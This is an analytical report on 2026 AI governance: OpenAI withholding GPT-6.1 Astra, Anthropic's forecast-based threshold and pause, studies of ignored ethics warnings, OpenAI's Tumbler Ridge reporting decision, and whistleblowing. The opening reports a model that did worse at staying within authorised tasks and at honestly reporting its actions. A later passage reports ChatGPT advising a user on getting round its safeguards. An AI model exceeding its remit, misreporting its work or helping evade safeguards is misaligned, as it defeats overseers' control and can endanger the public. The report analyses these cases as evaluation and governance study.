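On 28 September OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, the successor to a model it had launched only weeks earlier. The company said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*). It was due to power ChatGPT and OpenAI's coding tool the following month. OpenAI's head of safety, Saachi Jain, said that it had done worse than its predecessor on two evaluations, one on staying within its authorised tasks and the other on reporting what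 it had done (Kanchwala, 2026, *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*).

This is the clearest case of 2026 in which internal tests stopped a planned commercial product. It cost OpenAI less than it might have because customers could keep using GPT-6 Astra, which was already on the market. A company with nothing else to sell would have been under much more pressure to release the model.

The tests gave a reason to hold the model back, but an executive still had to decide that the reason was enough. The Preparedness Framework's thresholds are based on how dangerous a model's abilities are, so a model that becomes less honest without becoming more capable would not cross a new one. The framework counts signs of deception as evidence about whether safeguards are adequate, but it sets no pass mark. "Didn't quite meet the bar" sounds like a narrow failure, and a different executive with the same results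 might have released the model with a warning.

A named person, Jain, publicly gave the company's reasons, but that does not show who made the decision. If the company followed its framework, the chief executive or a delegate made the final decision, using evidence from Jain's team. A case in which OpenAI's safety staff wanted to stop a release and the chief executive disagreed would be better evidence of whether the staff have the power to stop one.

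### A threshold that depends on a forecast

Anthropic's policy contains a threshold for AI that dramatically speeds up AI research. One way to reach it is for the pace of progress to double, mainly because AI is doing the research, so that two years of normal progress happen in one. If bigger computers and better methods together normally made training 9 times as effective in a year, the yearly gain would have to reach about 81 times (9 × 9). The definition, which Anthropic has revised twice since February, covers doublings the company expects as well as those it has observed.

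On 10 November Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) points out that a document published with the company's newest model, dated one day earlier, gave a different conclusion about that model, while calling the assessment uncertain. The two statements are compatible, because one concerns a single model and the other the direction of the company's research. Together they show that the decision was largely a forecast, and two careful people could disagree about next year after looking at the same figures.

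Including expectations makes the threshold safer. If a company had to wait until it had measured a doubling, the faster progress would already be under way when the safeguards became necessary. But expectations also make the threshold harder to check, because outsiders have to trust the forecaster. Anthropic's policy partly addresses this by requiring an outside review whenever a Risk Report covers a model past the threshold and the public version leaves out important information.

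Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that the company paused the general release of new advanced models on 30 November. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced the decision in an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), in which he argues that the risks of AI depend heavily on the choices of the people who build it. Since April, Anthropic's policy has stated explicitly that the company may pause whenever it thinks this appropriate, even when no rule requires it.

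The pause is meant to let the company's safety and security measures keep up with its models. Under version 3.4, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer will judge when those measures have done so.

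## Why concerns known to staff fail to change decisions

An ethics office or a release threshold can address only problems that someone reports to the people in charge. Staff often know about a problem before release, yet the company releases the product unchanged. Several research teams have interviewed such staff since 2019. Over that time, companies hired specialists and then adopted procedures, but staff who found problems still had trouble getting them fixed.

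### From volunteers to procedures

For *Where Responsible AI meets Reality* (2021), Rakova, Yang and colleagues interviewed 26 people in late 2019 who worked on the fairness or social effects of AI. The interviewees came from 19 organisations on four continents, though 21 of the 26 were in the United States. Eleven volunteered for this work outside their official jobs. Most interviewees described companies that acted only after bad press or pressure from regulators, and some had learned to ask in meetings what would happen if ProPublica, an investigative news organisation, found out. In several companies, managers set up a full-time team only after volunteers had looked into possible bias in models that were about to go into use. Many volunteers had trouble fitting this work into their performance reviews, because their employers mostly measured them on work that brought in revenue.

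Full-time specialists had their own problems. For *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023) interviewed 25 people, 21 of whom worked on responsible AI, and spent about 40 hours at industry talks, conferences and webinars in 2022. Many of the more than 150 people they approached refused, some because they had signed non-disclosure agreements.

Colleagues were usually friendly to ethics specialists, but product managers controlled the money and the schedule, so a fairness problem was likely to stay unfixed if fixing it would delay a launch. Companies also judged teams on figures such as revenue and monthly users. An intern whom the researchers call James had to show that his company would lose more money by leaving a harmful feature alone than by restricting it, and he could not remember anyone finding evidence that strong. Frequent reorganisations, which gave James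 three bosses in three months, made things worse because specialists without authority relied on personal contacts and lost them whenever teams changed.

Ali and colleagues call these specialists "ethics entrepreneurs" because they had to build support for each change themselves. One avoided the words "fairness" and "ethics" and offered to help teams make a better product. Whether a company fixed a problem depended heavily on who raised it and how well they got on with the product team. Raising problems could also put the specialists' careers at risk. A man who had started his company's AI ethics work left because he expected to discover a serious problem just before a launch and have no protection if he reported it. Interviewees thought colleagues from marginalised groups ran a greater risk and were often the most committed to the work.

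By 2023 some companies required an ethics review before releasing a product. *Minimum Viable Ethics* (Ahlawat, Winecoff and Mayer, 2024) is based on interviews, held between February and July 2023, with 26 AI ethics professionals in the United States who worked for eight technology companies with between 300 and 300,000 employees. In the companies with the most developed procedures, product teams had to submit documents and pass several checkpoints, and reviewers could insist on essential changes before release. Teams that expected a review had to think about possible harms in advance.

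Even so, the specialists had much more control over measuring problems than over fixing them. Fixing a problem, unlike measuring it, may delay a launch or remove a feature that the sales team wants. One scientist, whose company had clear ethics guidelines and release procedures, joined a major project three months before release and was told, "It doesn't matter what you find or what you think. Do your best." Two interviewees said that companies had already known about some of the faults in generative AI products that made the news after release, but had not made them a priority.

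The specialists had most success when they could point to a law. One said that a lawyer who called something a legal requirement could override any number of unhappy executives. But relying on the law also narrowed what they worked on. A product manager saw "virtually no way" to get a fairness problem fixed if it carried no legal risk and the fix would hurt the product. Donig's *The Structural Failures Thwarting Responsible AI Development* reports a shift in hiring from ethics to compliance, with ethics-focused roles falling from 58% of responsible-technology jobs in 2021 to 8% in 2025. Because these figures are shares, part of the fall reflects rapid growth in compliance jobs.

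*AI engineers know the ethical risks presented by AI* (University of Manchester, 2026) reports on in-depth interviews with engineers who build AI in technology, finance, semiconductor manufacturing and research organisations. The engineers could readily name problems such as unfair automated decisions, and many described safeguards they wanted to add, but they lacked the authority to do so and their employers rewarded speed. The researchers call this "ethical awareness without ethical agency", and use "compliance theatre" for companies that signal a commitment to ethics without consistently acting on it. The university's announcement does not give the number of interviewees, and the team plans a larger survey.

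These studies interviewed different kinds of people in different firms, so they cannot establish a trend. They also rely mainly on people who wanted changes and did not get them. Product managers might remember some of the same warnings as vague or mistaken, and people whose companies deal with concerns quickly have less to complain about. But one finding is harder to attribute to frustration. Ali and colleagues also contacted ten product managers at large technology firms, and of the six who replied, only one had heard of a responsible AI team at their company.

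### How a company can follow its policy and change nothing

In an early account of decoupling, the sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan argued in 1977 that organisations adopt formal structures to look legitimate while daily work goes on much as before. For example, a school principal may introduce a policy to improve teaching but seldom visit classrooms to see whether teachers follow it.

Sometimes people ignore the policy. *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model* (2025) describes teams that largely ignored the templates for assessing an AI system's risks. One developer said she would use them only if the company made her, and another team filled them in afterwards to show clients that it had complied.

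In other cases, people follow the policy and it still changes nothing. Ahlawat and colleagues describe an ethics team that managed to add a fairness measure to the platform the company used to test product changes. Engineers could then see the measure, and the company could truthfully have told an auditor that it measured fairness, but nobody had to act on the results.

A company can carry out an ethics policy that doesn't work, and this kind of decoupling is harder to spot than open neglect of the policy. Ali and colleagues expect it to be common in AI ethics, partly because results are hard to measure. A company can count completed reviews but not the harms they prevented. Openly neglecting a published policy is also embarrassing, so a company has much more reason to carry it out than to check whether it works.

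Staff concerns can fail to change decisions without anyone intending it. When specialists showed engineers how a model performed for different groups, the engineers often asked what figure they had to reach, such as 80% or 85%. The specialists had no agreed answer, and an engineer with a deadline is unlikely to spend a week improving a number that nobody has called too low.

### Three points at which a warning can get lost

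Gogoll (2026) argues in *The Ethical Knowledge Gap* that companies would often miss ethical problems even if everyone in them meant well. The argument is theoretical. Its main example is an invented insurance company, where a data engineer notices that the pricing system turns customers' addresses into statistics about their neighbourhoods.

The relevant facts are spread across the company, and nobody knows all of them. The engineer knows that the statistics closely track race and income. The actuaries, who calculate risk, know that the model sets prices for health and life insurance. The lawyers know that many places forbid pricing by race but that the law on indirect substitutes for race is unclear. The marketing staff know that the company advertises fair pricing, and the managers know that they want to avoid such substitutes. Someone who knew all five things could see that the company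 may be charging people more because of their race while advertising its fairness.

Gogoll draws on the economist Friedrich Hayek, who argued in 1945 that no central planner could collect all the knowledge scattered through an economy. Prices make this unnecessary, because buyers can respond to a shortage without knowing what caused it. Budgets and targets do a similar job for costs inside companies, though less well, but companies have no equivalent for ethics. If a choice of training data will make a hiring tool turn away older women, no figure in the budget changes until the harm becomes public.

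The engineer may also fail to recognise what the facts mean. In engineering terms, the neighbourhood statistics are useful because they improve the model's predictions. This description is accurate, so the engineer has no reason to look for another. Gogoll suspects that experience can make this worse. Senior engineers know more about the customers, but they have also spent years sorting decisions into categories such as performance and maintenance. Gogoll presents this as a claim that still needs testing.

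If the engineer does raise the issue, the warning can weaken as it passes between roles. A manager may treat it as a measurement task and ask for a statistical analysis. Someone else may send it to the lawyers, who do not understand the technical step and reply "proceed with caution". Another team may say that it only builds the model and that the actuaries decide how to use it. Colleagues trust the engineer's account of how the system works but may see a comment on fairness as outside the engineer's job. After a few such responses, engineers may stop raising concerns.

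The evidence that staff recognise ethical problems is mixed. The University of Manchester researchers found that engineers could identify them easily, and *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* reports that awareness has risen in more recent studies. But a data scientist in *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model*, when asked about one project, immediately said it raised no ethical concerns. Staff in that study also tended to overlook risks such as privacy violations when a project did not directly involve gender or race.

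These findings are compatible. An engineer who has agreed to an interview about ethics will probably think of some examples, but it is harder to notice during a week's work on a database that an address field may lead to racial discrimination.

### Measuring the gap

Gogoll also expresses the argument as a formula. An ethically relevant relation combines a fact about how a system works with a fact about the people or circumstances it affects. For instance, a hiring tool may mark applicants down for gaps in their careers, and many of the applicants may have taken time off to care for children. Either fact alone looks harmless. If R is the number of such relations in a decision and U is the number that the company acts on, the gap is

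G = 1 − U/R

A gap of 0 means that the company acts on all of them, and a gap of 1 means that it acts on none.

Gogoll uses made-up numbers to show how losses accumulate between the relations relevant to a decision and those that affect it. In the example, ten relations are relevant. Six are visible, meaning that at least one person knows the facts needed to see them. Staff recognise three of the six as ethical problems, and one of the three carries enough weight to affect the decision. The gap, which is the share of relevant relations that don't affect the decision, is 1 − 1/10 = 0.9.

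The example does not support Gogoll's conclusion that repairing one step while leaving the others unchanged "produces no net improvement". The company sees 60% of the relevant relations, recognises half of those and acts on a third of what it recognises. The table shows what happens if it fully repairs one or two steps and the other rates stay the same. The fractions are averages over many such decisions.

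| Steps repaired | Visible | Recognised | Acted on | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 3 | 1 | 0.90 |
| Visibility | 10 | 5 | 1.7 | 0.83 |
| Recognition | 6 | 6 | 2 | 0.80 |
| Acting on warnings | 6 | 3 | 3 | 0.70 |
| Visibility and recognition | 10 | 10 | 3.3 | 0.67 |
| Visibility and acting on warnings | 10 | 5 | 5 | 0.50 |
| Recognition and acting on warnings | 6 | 6 | 6 | 0.40 |

Fixing any one step helps. In this example, a company that acted on every warning it received would deal with three times as many problems as before, but would still miss seven out of ten. Fixing the weakest step always helps most, and here that step is acting on warnings. Ethics training would achieve less, because it mainly improves recognition of problems.

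Gogoll's stronger claim is true if one of the other rates is zero. For example, if managers ignore every warning, engineers who recognise more problems will not change any decisions. The claim may also hold if a team has time to fix only one problem before launch. The company would then fix one problem however many its staff reported, although more reports might help it choose the most serious.

The rates could also improve together. If staff fall silent after managers dismiss their concerns, as Gogoll argues, they may speak up more once they see a warning change a product. Nobody has measured which effect is stronger. Measuring this in advance would be difficult because researchers would have to recognise all the relevant relations to count them. After a harmful release, an investigator could get a rough figure by listing the problems that came to light and checking whether anybody had known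 the facts, seen the danger and reported it in each case.

The formula also gives every problem equal weight. A company with one dangerous fault and nine trivial ones would have a gap of 0.9 if it fixed only one of them, whether that was the dangerous fault or a trivial one.

### Managers who understand the warning

Under Gogoll's formal definition, a company has taken up a concern when the concern carries enough weight with at least one other person, even if that person has no power to make decisions. An ethics specialist may fully accept an engineer's warning and still fail to persuade the product manager. Many of the specialists interviewed in 2022 and 2023 described this situation.

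The usual economic explanation is that employees and managers have the wrong incentives. Gogoll replies that warnings often fail even where nobody is acting in bad faith. This is plausible, but incentives such as launch dates and revenue targets came up repeatedly in the interviews, and a manager can understand a warning and still put the launch first.

*Towards Creating Infrastructures for Values and Ethics Work* (Wong, 2025) describes a 2018 case at a large maker of business software. A user-experience designer, whom Wong calls Francine, and her colleagues learned that one of the company's clients was involved in harming migrant families trying to cross borders. The client wanted help with its software, so Francine and a co-worker drafted a letter objecting. Her manager was supportive, but a senior executive's answer amounted to "do your job", and the company eventually hired an outside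 contractor to help the client.

The executive knew the objection, so better communication would not have changed the result. The executive feared that if the objection succeeded, anyone might stop work because of their personal values. This worry about letting employees choose their own assignments is reasonable, but it does not settle whether the company should have helped this client.

Managers can also have good reasons for rejecting a warning. A company that acted on every concern would release very little. One ethics team in the study by Ahlawat and colleagues wanted to restrict how a generative AI product handled certain sensitive material. The product team refused to give up a feature it thought customers would like, but accepted stricter limits elsewhere. Some of the specialists thought that product managers should make the final decision, because a model also has to be useful and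 affordable. A manager who rejects a concern is still accountable if they have to explain why to someone who can object. In many of the cases the specialists described, nobody had to give such an explanation.

### Google's workshops

Google has run voluntary workshops to help its engineers recognise and discuss ethical problems. *Epistemic Trust as a Mechanism for Ethics Integration* (Lange, Keeling and colleagues, 2026) analyses more than 70 of these "moral imagination" workshops, which about 1,000 people attended between 2019 and 2025. All seven authors work or have worked for Google, and several helped develop the programme.

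A workshop usually lasted one or two days. Beforehand, the organisers talked to someone on the team and wrote a story set in the future about the team's technology. Participants played users, regulators or people trying to misuse the product, then discussed which values were at stake. They wrote down what they would do, ideally in the documents that already set the team's goals or described its product.

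Lange and colleagues list 24 ways the workshops went wrong. Participants lost interest when the facilitators used philosophical terms or told stories too far from the team's work. Groups of more than 20 tended to make shallower commitments than groups of eight to 16. Some people who had sat through compulsory ethics training or a disappointing review arrived expecting to be attacked. Teams close to a launch tended to postpone the discussion. Participants also passed problems to others, with remarks such as "legal would need to weigh in".

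The organisers worked around some of these problems. In one workshop, the lead facilitator described the team's system incorrectly and several engineers visibly withdrew. After a colleague who knew the technology better admitted the mistake and explained why the ethical point still held, the engineers rejoined the discussion. In another workshop, a senior manager dominated the discussion while junior staff stayed quiet. The facilitators asked everyone to write down their answers before anyone spoke, and by the afternoon the junior engineers were challenging the manager.

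Facilitators thought that fitting the story to the team's own project mattered most to a workshop's success, but whether the workshop had a lasting effect depended mostly on what the team wrote down. Teams that put their commitments into their project goals or product documents were still discussing them later, while workshops that ended in general discussion usually had little lasting effect. One team still shelved its written commitments when a corporate restructuring changed the project, but a presentation and an internal website it had made kept the discussion going and interested neighbouring teams.

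This evidence comes from facilitators' notes, observation of ten workshops, and interviews with facilitators and some participants. Nobody compared these teams with similar ones that did not attend, or systematically checked whether teams kept their commitments. Teams that wrote firm goals may have been keener from the start. Lange and colleagues acknowledge these limits and accept that a workshop for one team cannot resolve a conflict between the company's commercial interests and the public good. In Gogoll's terms, a workshop may help engineers recognise problems and listen to each other, but the executive who sets the launch date usually does not attend.

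The teams that most needed a workshop may have been the least likely to volunteer. Compulsory attendance would reach them but might bring back the resentment the organisers were trying to avoid. Some companies in the study by Ahlawat and colleagues dealt with a similar problem by introducing their release reviews gradually. The reviews were optional at first, and ethics staff had to go from team to team asking people to take part. Once product teams were used to the reviews, the companies made them compulsory with support from senior managers.

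## OpenAI and the Tumbler Ridge shooting: a threshold, a staff debate and a decision

In June 2025 an automated system at OpenAI flagged the account of a ChatGPT user who had spent several days describing scenarios involving gun violence. About a dozen employees discussed the conversations, and some urged senior managers to tell the Canadian police, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in The Decoder's *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs*. OpenAI banned the account but did not contact the police.

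On 10 February 2026 the user, aged 18, killed her mother and her 11-year-old half-brother at their home in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia. She then killed five students and an education assistant at the local secondary school before killing herself. About 25 other people were injured.

OpenAI told the Journal that it would have contacted the police only if it had seen a "credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm to others". O'Leary (2026), the company's vice president of global policy, gave Canadian ministers a similar explanation in a letter after the shooting. The user had also opened a second account. OpenAI's system for detecting returning offenders missed it, and the company found it only after her name became public.

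### Who made the decision

Reports differ on who decided against telling the police. The Decoder attributes the decision to management, and The Next Web's *OpenAI knew. It chose not to call the police* (2026) describes leaders overruling the staff who wanted to alert them. But in *Sam Altman apologizes to Canadian town where OpenAI failed to alert police*, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) wrote that the dozen employees debated whether to tell the police and "ultimately decided not to". All three rely on the Journal's story, so they are not independent sources.

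Thirty lawsuits filed in September 2026 allege that OpenAI's investigators found a credible threat and recommended telling the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP), but that the global affairs team, which handles public relations and politics under Chris Lehane, overruled them (Bond, 2026, *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*). One complaint alleges "on information and belief" that Lehane or someone in his chain of command made the decision and that the chief executive, Sam Altman, ratified it. Lawyers use this phrase for claims that their clients believe but do not know first-hand.

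Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, called it "absolutely false" that Lehane was involved in the original decision, and denied that public relations played any part. The investigators and the legal department report to Kwon, who said that these teams set and apply the standards for contacting the police. In his statement to Bond, Kwon did not name the person who decided.

### What OpenAI could have known in June 2025

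The user's messages look much more alarming now that we know what she did. In June 2025 the reviewers had several days of conversations that they thought bad enough for a ban. They could not have seen anything she wrote on the second account. Mother Jones, an American magazine, has since reported that ChatGPT praised an ammunition device she had made and advised her on getting round its safeguards. The reviewers can be blamed for overlooking those exchanges only if the exchanges took place before the ban.

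It would be fairer to compare her account with the others that OpenAI flagged that summer. If reviewers saw 500 similar accounts and only this user went on to attack anyone, they may have had no way to pick her out. If hers was among the worst three, the decision looks much less reasonable. Osman (2026), in *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons*, reported that in March 2026 Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, asked OpenAI to reassess every message it had flagged in the past year for referral to the RCMP. A review like that could supply the comparison.

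OpenAI may also have missed a chance to refer the account to the police that did not depend on hindsight. In a letter dated 26 February 2026, O'Leary wrote that the company had brought in mental health, behavioural and law enforcement experts "several months ago" to refine its criteria, and had made them more flexible. Under the new criteria, O'Leary wrote, OpenAI would refer the account to the police. If those criteria were in force before the shooting, as the letter's timing suggests, staff could have applied them to accounts the company had already banned, and had good reason to do so because the company had decided its old criteria were too strict.

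Nobody knows whether a report would have prevented the shooting. The police might have found no grounds to act, or visited once and left.

### The case for a high threshold

People discuss violence with chatbots for many innocent reasons. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) lists asking about the news, expressing fear or anger, and writing fiction among them. Reporting a novelist or a frightened teenager to the police exposes their private conversations and may bring armed officers to their door.

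Because attackers are rare, even careful reviewers would mostly report people who were never going to hurt anyone. Suppose reviewers read 10,000 worrying accounts in a year, and ten of those users go on to attack someone. The figures below are invented, but any realistic ones would show a similar pattern.

| | High threshold | Low threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Future attackers reported, out of 10 | 4 | 9 |
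| Other users reported, out of 9,990 | 100 (1%) | 1,998 (20%) |
| Reports for each future attacker found | 26 | 223 |

With the low threshold, the company finds five more attackers but also reports about 1,900 more harmless people. If the police receive 223 reports for every real threat, they may stop taking the reports seriously.

The mistakes may also affect some groups more than others. In *AI GOVERNANCE* (2026), an interview published by CIVICUS, an international alliance of civil society groups, the researcher Caio Machado notes that some hate speech detection systems disproportionately flag African American English as offensive. He warns that threat detection systems could have similar biases, and that a broad legal duty to report could push companies to refer ambiguous cases.

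In August 2025, two months after the ban, OpenAI disclosed that it might refer threats against others to the police. Al-Sibai reported for the news site Futurism that people were "incensed". Someone troubled by violent thoughts might stop confiding in a chatbot that could report them, and so miss its advice to get help.

### The case for a lower threshold

The ban stopped OpenAI from seeing what the user did on that account, but it did not make anybody in Tumbler Ridge safer, because she opened another account.

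A company that has read only someone's chats is badly placed to judge whether a threat is credible. The police can check for earlier calls to the person's address or records of gun ownership. OpenAI's doubts about credibility were therefore partly a reason to pass the information on. Requiring a threat to be imminent causes a different problem, because people planning violence may not tell a chatbot whom they will attack, how or when. O'Leary accepts this point in the letter.

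The two mistakes also do very unequal harm. Most people would accept many unnecessary police visits, though not an unlimited number, to prevent eight deaths. Machado adds that, according to the lawsuits, OpenAI once locked down its offices and notified the San Francisco police about a threat to its own staff. The circumstances differed, but the contrast raises the question of whether the company judges threats to outsiders by the same standard.

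The argument about false alarms is strongest against sending the police everything an automated system flags. It is weaker when several trained reviewers have read the conversations and are still worried, because few accounts get that far. A company could therefore keep a high bar for reporting accounts that only software has flagged, and a lower one for accounts that still worry its reviewers.

### Whether staff may depart from the threshold

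The reported debate may have been about whether the account met the threshold, or about whether to report it even if it fell short. The Next Web supports the first reading, reporting that some employees saw signs of "an imminent risk of serious harm to others". The second reading raises the question of whether a company should let its staff depart from its own rule.

A fixed threshold protects users from reviewers who are unusually nervous or dislike their politics, and from managers who want to report them, or avoid reporting them, for the sake of publicity. If the plaintiffs are right about the global affairs team, OpenAI's problem was that the wrong people had too much discretion.

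But the people who set a threshold cannot foresee every case, and a reviewer who has read the whole conversation knows things that they did not. The wording also matters. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most*, the post that caused the anger in August 2025, says the company "may refer" a case to the police if reviewers find an imminent threat, which allows a report but does not require one. In April 2026 OpenAI wrote instead that "we notify law enforcement" in such cases.

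A company could allow discretion only in favour of reporting. Staff would have to report every case above the threshold, and a trained reviewer could also report a case below it after writing down the reasons. Nobody could block a required report to avoid embarrassment. This would produce more false alarms, so a safer version might send disputed cases to an independent threat-assessment professional before anyone called the police. Disagreement among a dozen people who have read the same messages is a good reason to ask someone with more expertise.

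OpenAI's current criteria leave more to judgement than the old ones. Mental health and behavioural experts help assess difficult cases, and a user no longer has to mention a target, means and timing to meet them. The change should catch more dangerous people, but outsiders will find it harder to tell whether the company followed its own criteria.

### Who is accountable for what

The employees who argued for a report deserve little or no blame for the decision, because they noticed the danger and told people with more power. Whether they should also have gone to the police depends on whether employees have a duty to report outside the firm.

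Whoever made the decision must be able to justify it. "The account did not meet our threshold" is only the start of an answer, because "credible" and "imminent" are matters of judgement and some staff had judged differently. The decision may have been an honest mistake if those responsible read the conversations carefully and weighed the objections, but they deserve serious blame if they were thinking about publicity, as the plaintiffs allege. If the group decided together, the employees who argued against a report also have to explain their reasons.

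The people who wrote the threshold are responsible for its wording. If the decision-makers applied the rule correctly, most of the fault lies with the rule, which required signs of imminent planning. Threat assessment specialists could have told those who wrote it in advance that people planning violence do not always reveal such details. OpenAI seems to have brought in outside experts to refine the criteria only after it banned the account.

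The company can be at fault even if each of these people acted reasonably. It collected information that lives could have depended on, and gave its staff few options between closing an account and calling the police. By Kwon's description, the same teams define the standard and apply it, so a mistake in the standard could easily go unnoticed. Until the shooting, nobody outside OpenAI knew about the decision, so nobody outside could ask for the reasons.

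### The apology and the new practice

Canadian ministers summoned OpenAI's safety team to Ottawa on 24 February 2026. The next day they threatened to legislate if the company did not quickly improve its safety protocols, according to Reuters' *Canada tells OpenAI to boost safety measures* (2026). In a letter a day later, O'Leary promised direct contacts with Canadian police and better detection of banned users who return.

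In a letter to the town dated 23 April, Altman wrote that he was "deeply sorry that we did not alert law enforcement". The Next Web criticised the letter for not mentioning that employees had wanted a report. David Eby, the premier of British Columbia, called the apology necessary but "grossly insufficient". An apology from a chief executive gives the public somebody to question, but his letter did not explain who had made the decision or why.

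OpenAI referred more than 200 cases to the police between July and September 2026. That is a little over two a day for a service with hundreds of millions of users, so the looser criteria do not seem to have produced a large number of reports. But *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (Rijo, 2026) points out that the company gave no earlier figure for comparison. The number also does not show how many of the reports were justified or how many threats the company missed. OpenAI has promised a safety report every six months from early 2027.

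### The lawsuits

The family of a badly wounded 12-year-old girl sued OpenAI in British Columbia in March, then joined six other families in suing the company in California in April. Thirty more cases followed in September, and the government of British Columbia brought another in October, so OpenAI faces 38 lawsuits in US federal court. The victims and their families accuse the company of negligence and of aiding and abetting the shooting. Eby blamed OpenAI for the September cases, saying it had walked away from mediation (The Canadian Press, *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits*, 2026).

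*OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits* (Weichel, 2026) reports that OpenAI first argued that the cases belonged in British Columbia, where the witnesses and records are. On 7 December it also argued that it had no legal duty to warn the police, because it does not have the special duty of a psychotherapist whose patient threatens an identifiable person. In the same filing, OpenAI said that ChatGPT had refused the user's prompts more than 1,800 times and recommended professional help more than 500 times, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026). These figures may help to show that the chatbot's safeguards often worked, but a user who keeps asking after hundreds of refusals is also a warning sign for the company.

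No court had ruled on negligence by then. The most important ruling so far came on 3 December, when Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley refused OpenAI's request to seal all of the chat logs, as reported in The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026). She allowed only narrow redactions of material such as operational guidance on making weapons, and ordered the plaintiffs to file their complaints publicly on 8 December. The two sides still have to settle how much of the complete logs to publish. Those logs would be the best evidence of whether the decision in June 2025 was reasonable.

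### Rules proposed in Canada

Eby wants a national threshold above which AI companies must alert the authorities. In April, a federal task force was reviewing how AI companies report threats, and the government had proposed a law to help police obtain data from foreign companies. The proposed law did not require companies to report threats on their own initiative. In late November, Canada still had no binding AI law, according to CIVICUS, so OpenAI could change its criteria again without outside approval.

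Machado thinks a reporting law should set a clear threshold, require human review and bring in trained threat assessors for ambiguous cases. It should also make clear to users when a company may share their conversations, and give people who are wrongly flagged a way to seek redress. If the law punished companies only for the threats they failed to report, they would have a strong incentive to report too many, and a right to redress would discourage careless reports.

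## Objecting, reporting and resigning

The OpenAI employees who wanted to alert the police about the Tumbler Ridge user lost the argument and, as far as outsiders know, did not pursue it further. An employee in that position can still take the objection to someone more senior, refuse to do the work, tell an outsider, or leave.

### Four ways to act on a disagreement

Internal objection means telling someone in the company who could change a decision that the decision is wrong. Conscientious refusal means declining a particular piece of work on moral grounds while staying in the job. A whistleblower gives outsiders information about a serious wrong or danger that the organisation has not made public, though many laws and company policies also use the word for people who report internally. Resigning in protest means leaving over a moral disagreement and saying so publicly.

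Suppose a tester learns that the vice president will release the hiring tool despite its poor results for women over fifty.

| | What the tester does | Does the tester keep the job? | Who learns about the problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal objection | Writes to the vice president, then to the directors | Usually | People inside the company |
| Conscientious refusal | Declines to prepare the release documents | Only if the company tolerates it | Perhaps only the tester's manager |
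| Whistleblowing | Sends the results to a regulator or journalist | Often not | Outsiders, with evidence |
| Resignation in protest | Leaves and explains why | No | Outsiders, perhaps without evidence |

Refusal keeps the tester out of the wrongdoing but seldom stops it, because a colleague can prepare the documents instead. Doctors in many countries have a legal right to refuse to perform abortions. Engineers have no general right of this kind, so a company may treat their refusal as misconduct.

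The economist Albert Hirschman wrote in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) that people who are unhappy with an organisation can leave it, which he called exit, or try to change it, which he called voice. Managers listen more carefully to people who could easily leave. But when leaving is easy, the people who care most about quality, who would be the most effective critics, tend to go first.

Hirschman also saw that people cannot always escape an organisation's effects by leaving it. Parents who move their child out of a bad state school still live among the people it educates. Similarly, a researcher who leaves an AI company for fear that it will cause a catastrophe would still be affected if one happened.

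### When whistleblowing is permitted and when it is required

The philosopher Richard De George proposed the best-known conditions for whistleblowing in the early 1980s. He developed them while writing about the Ford Pinto, a car whose fuel tank could rupture and catch fire when another vehicle hit it from behind. In his view, an employee is permitted to blow the whistle if:

1. The company's product or policy will do serious and considerable harm to the public.
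2. The employee has reported the threat to their immediate superior and explained the moral concern.
3. The superior has done nothing effective, and the employee has tried the other channels inside the company, up to the board if necessary.

The employee is required to blow the whistle if two further conditions hold:

4. The employee has documents that would convince a reasonable, impartial observer that the danger is serious and likely.
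5. The employee has good reason to think that going public will bring about the necessary changes, and the chance of success is worth the personal risk.

The tester might well meet all five conditions. The test results are documents, and a regulator that enforces discrimination law could force the company to act. For a researcher who fears that future AI will escape human control, the evidence is a forecast on which experts disagree, so even the first condition is in doubt, and the fourth is almost certainly not met.

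The philosopher Michael Davis made the main objection in *Some Paradoxes of Whistleblowing* (1996). De George treats the whistleblower like a passer-by who should prevent a harm if the personal risk is reasonable. But whistleblowers seldom prevent the harm and usually suffer for trying, so the fifth condition would excuse most of the people we admire for speaking out. Davis thought the duty comes from complicity. Roughly, employees must reveal what they know if they justifiably believe that the company is doing serious wrong and that their work will contribute to it unless they speak.

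Davis's theory fits the tester better than De George's does, because the company is using the tester's own work to support the release. It doesn't explain why a caterer who found the results on a meeting-room table should tell anyone. De George's focus on preventing harm explains this better. An employee could have a duty to speak up for either reason.

De George's third condition also takes time to meet, and employees who fear a shooting cannot spend a month working their way up to the board. The condition is most sensibly read as requiring them to try internal channels only as far as the danger allows, and only if those channels have some chance of working.

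### Channels inside the companies

Anthropic lists three channels for staff on its Transparency Hub, a web page about its safety practices that it updated in July 2026. Employees can report harmful uses of the company's products through an emergency alert system, suggest safety improvements in a general forum, and report possible violations of the Responsible Scaling Policy through an anonymous channel. The company promises confidentiality so that staff can report without fear of retaliation.

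Under the 2025 version of the policy, anonymous reports went to the Responsible Scaling Officer, who also helps to decide on releases. There had to be a way for reports about the officer's own conduct to reach at least one board member. Otherwise, the officer gave the board regular updates on substantial cases and overall trends. Directors would therefore usually learn about a complaint from someone who had worked on the decision behind it.

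Anonymity also gives less protection when few people know the facts. If only four people have seen a test result, the officer can probably guess who reported it. The channel is only for breaches of the policy, so a researcher who thinks the company is obeying its policy but moving too fast can use only the general forum.

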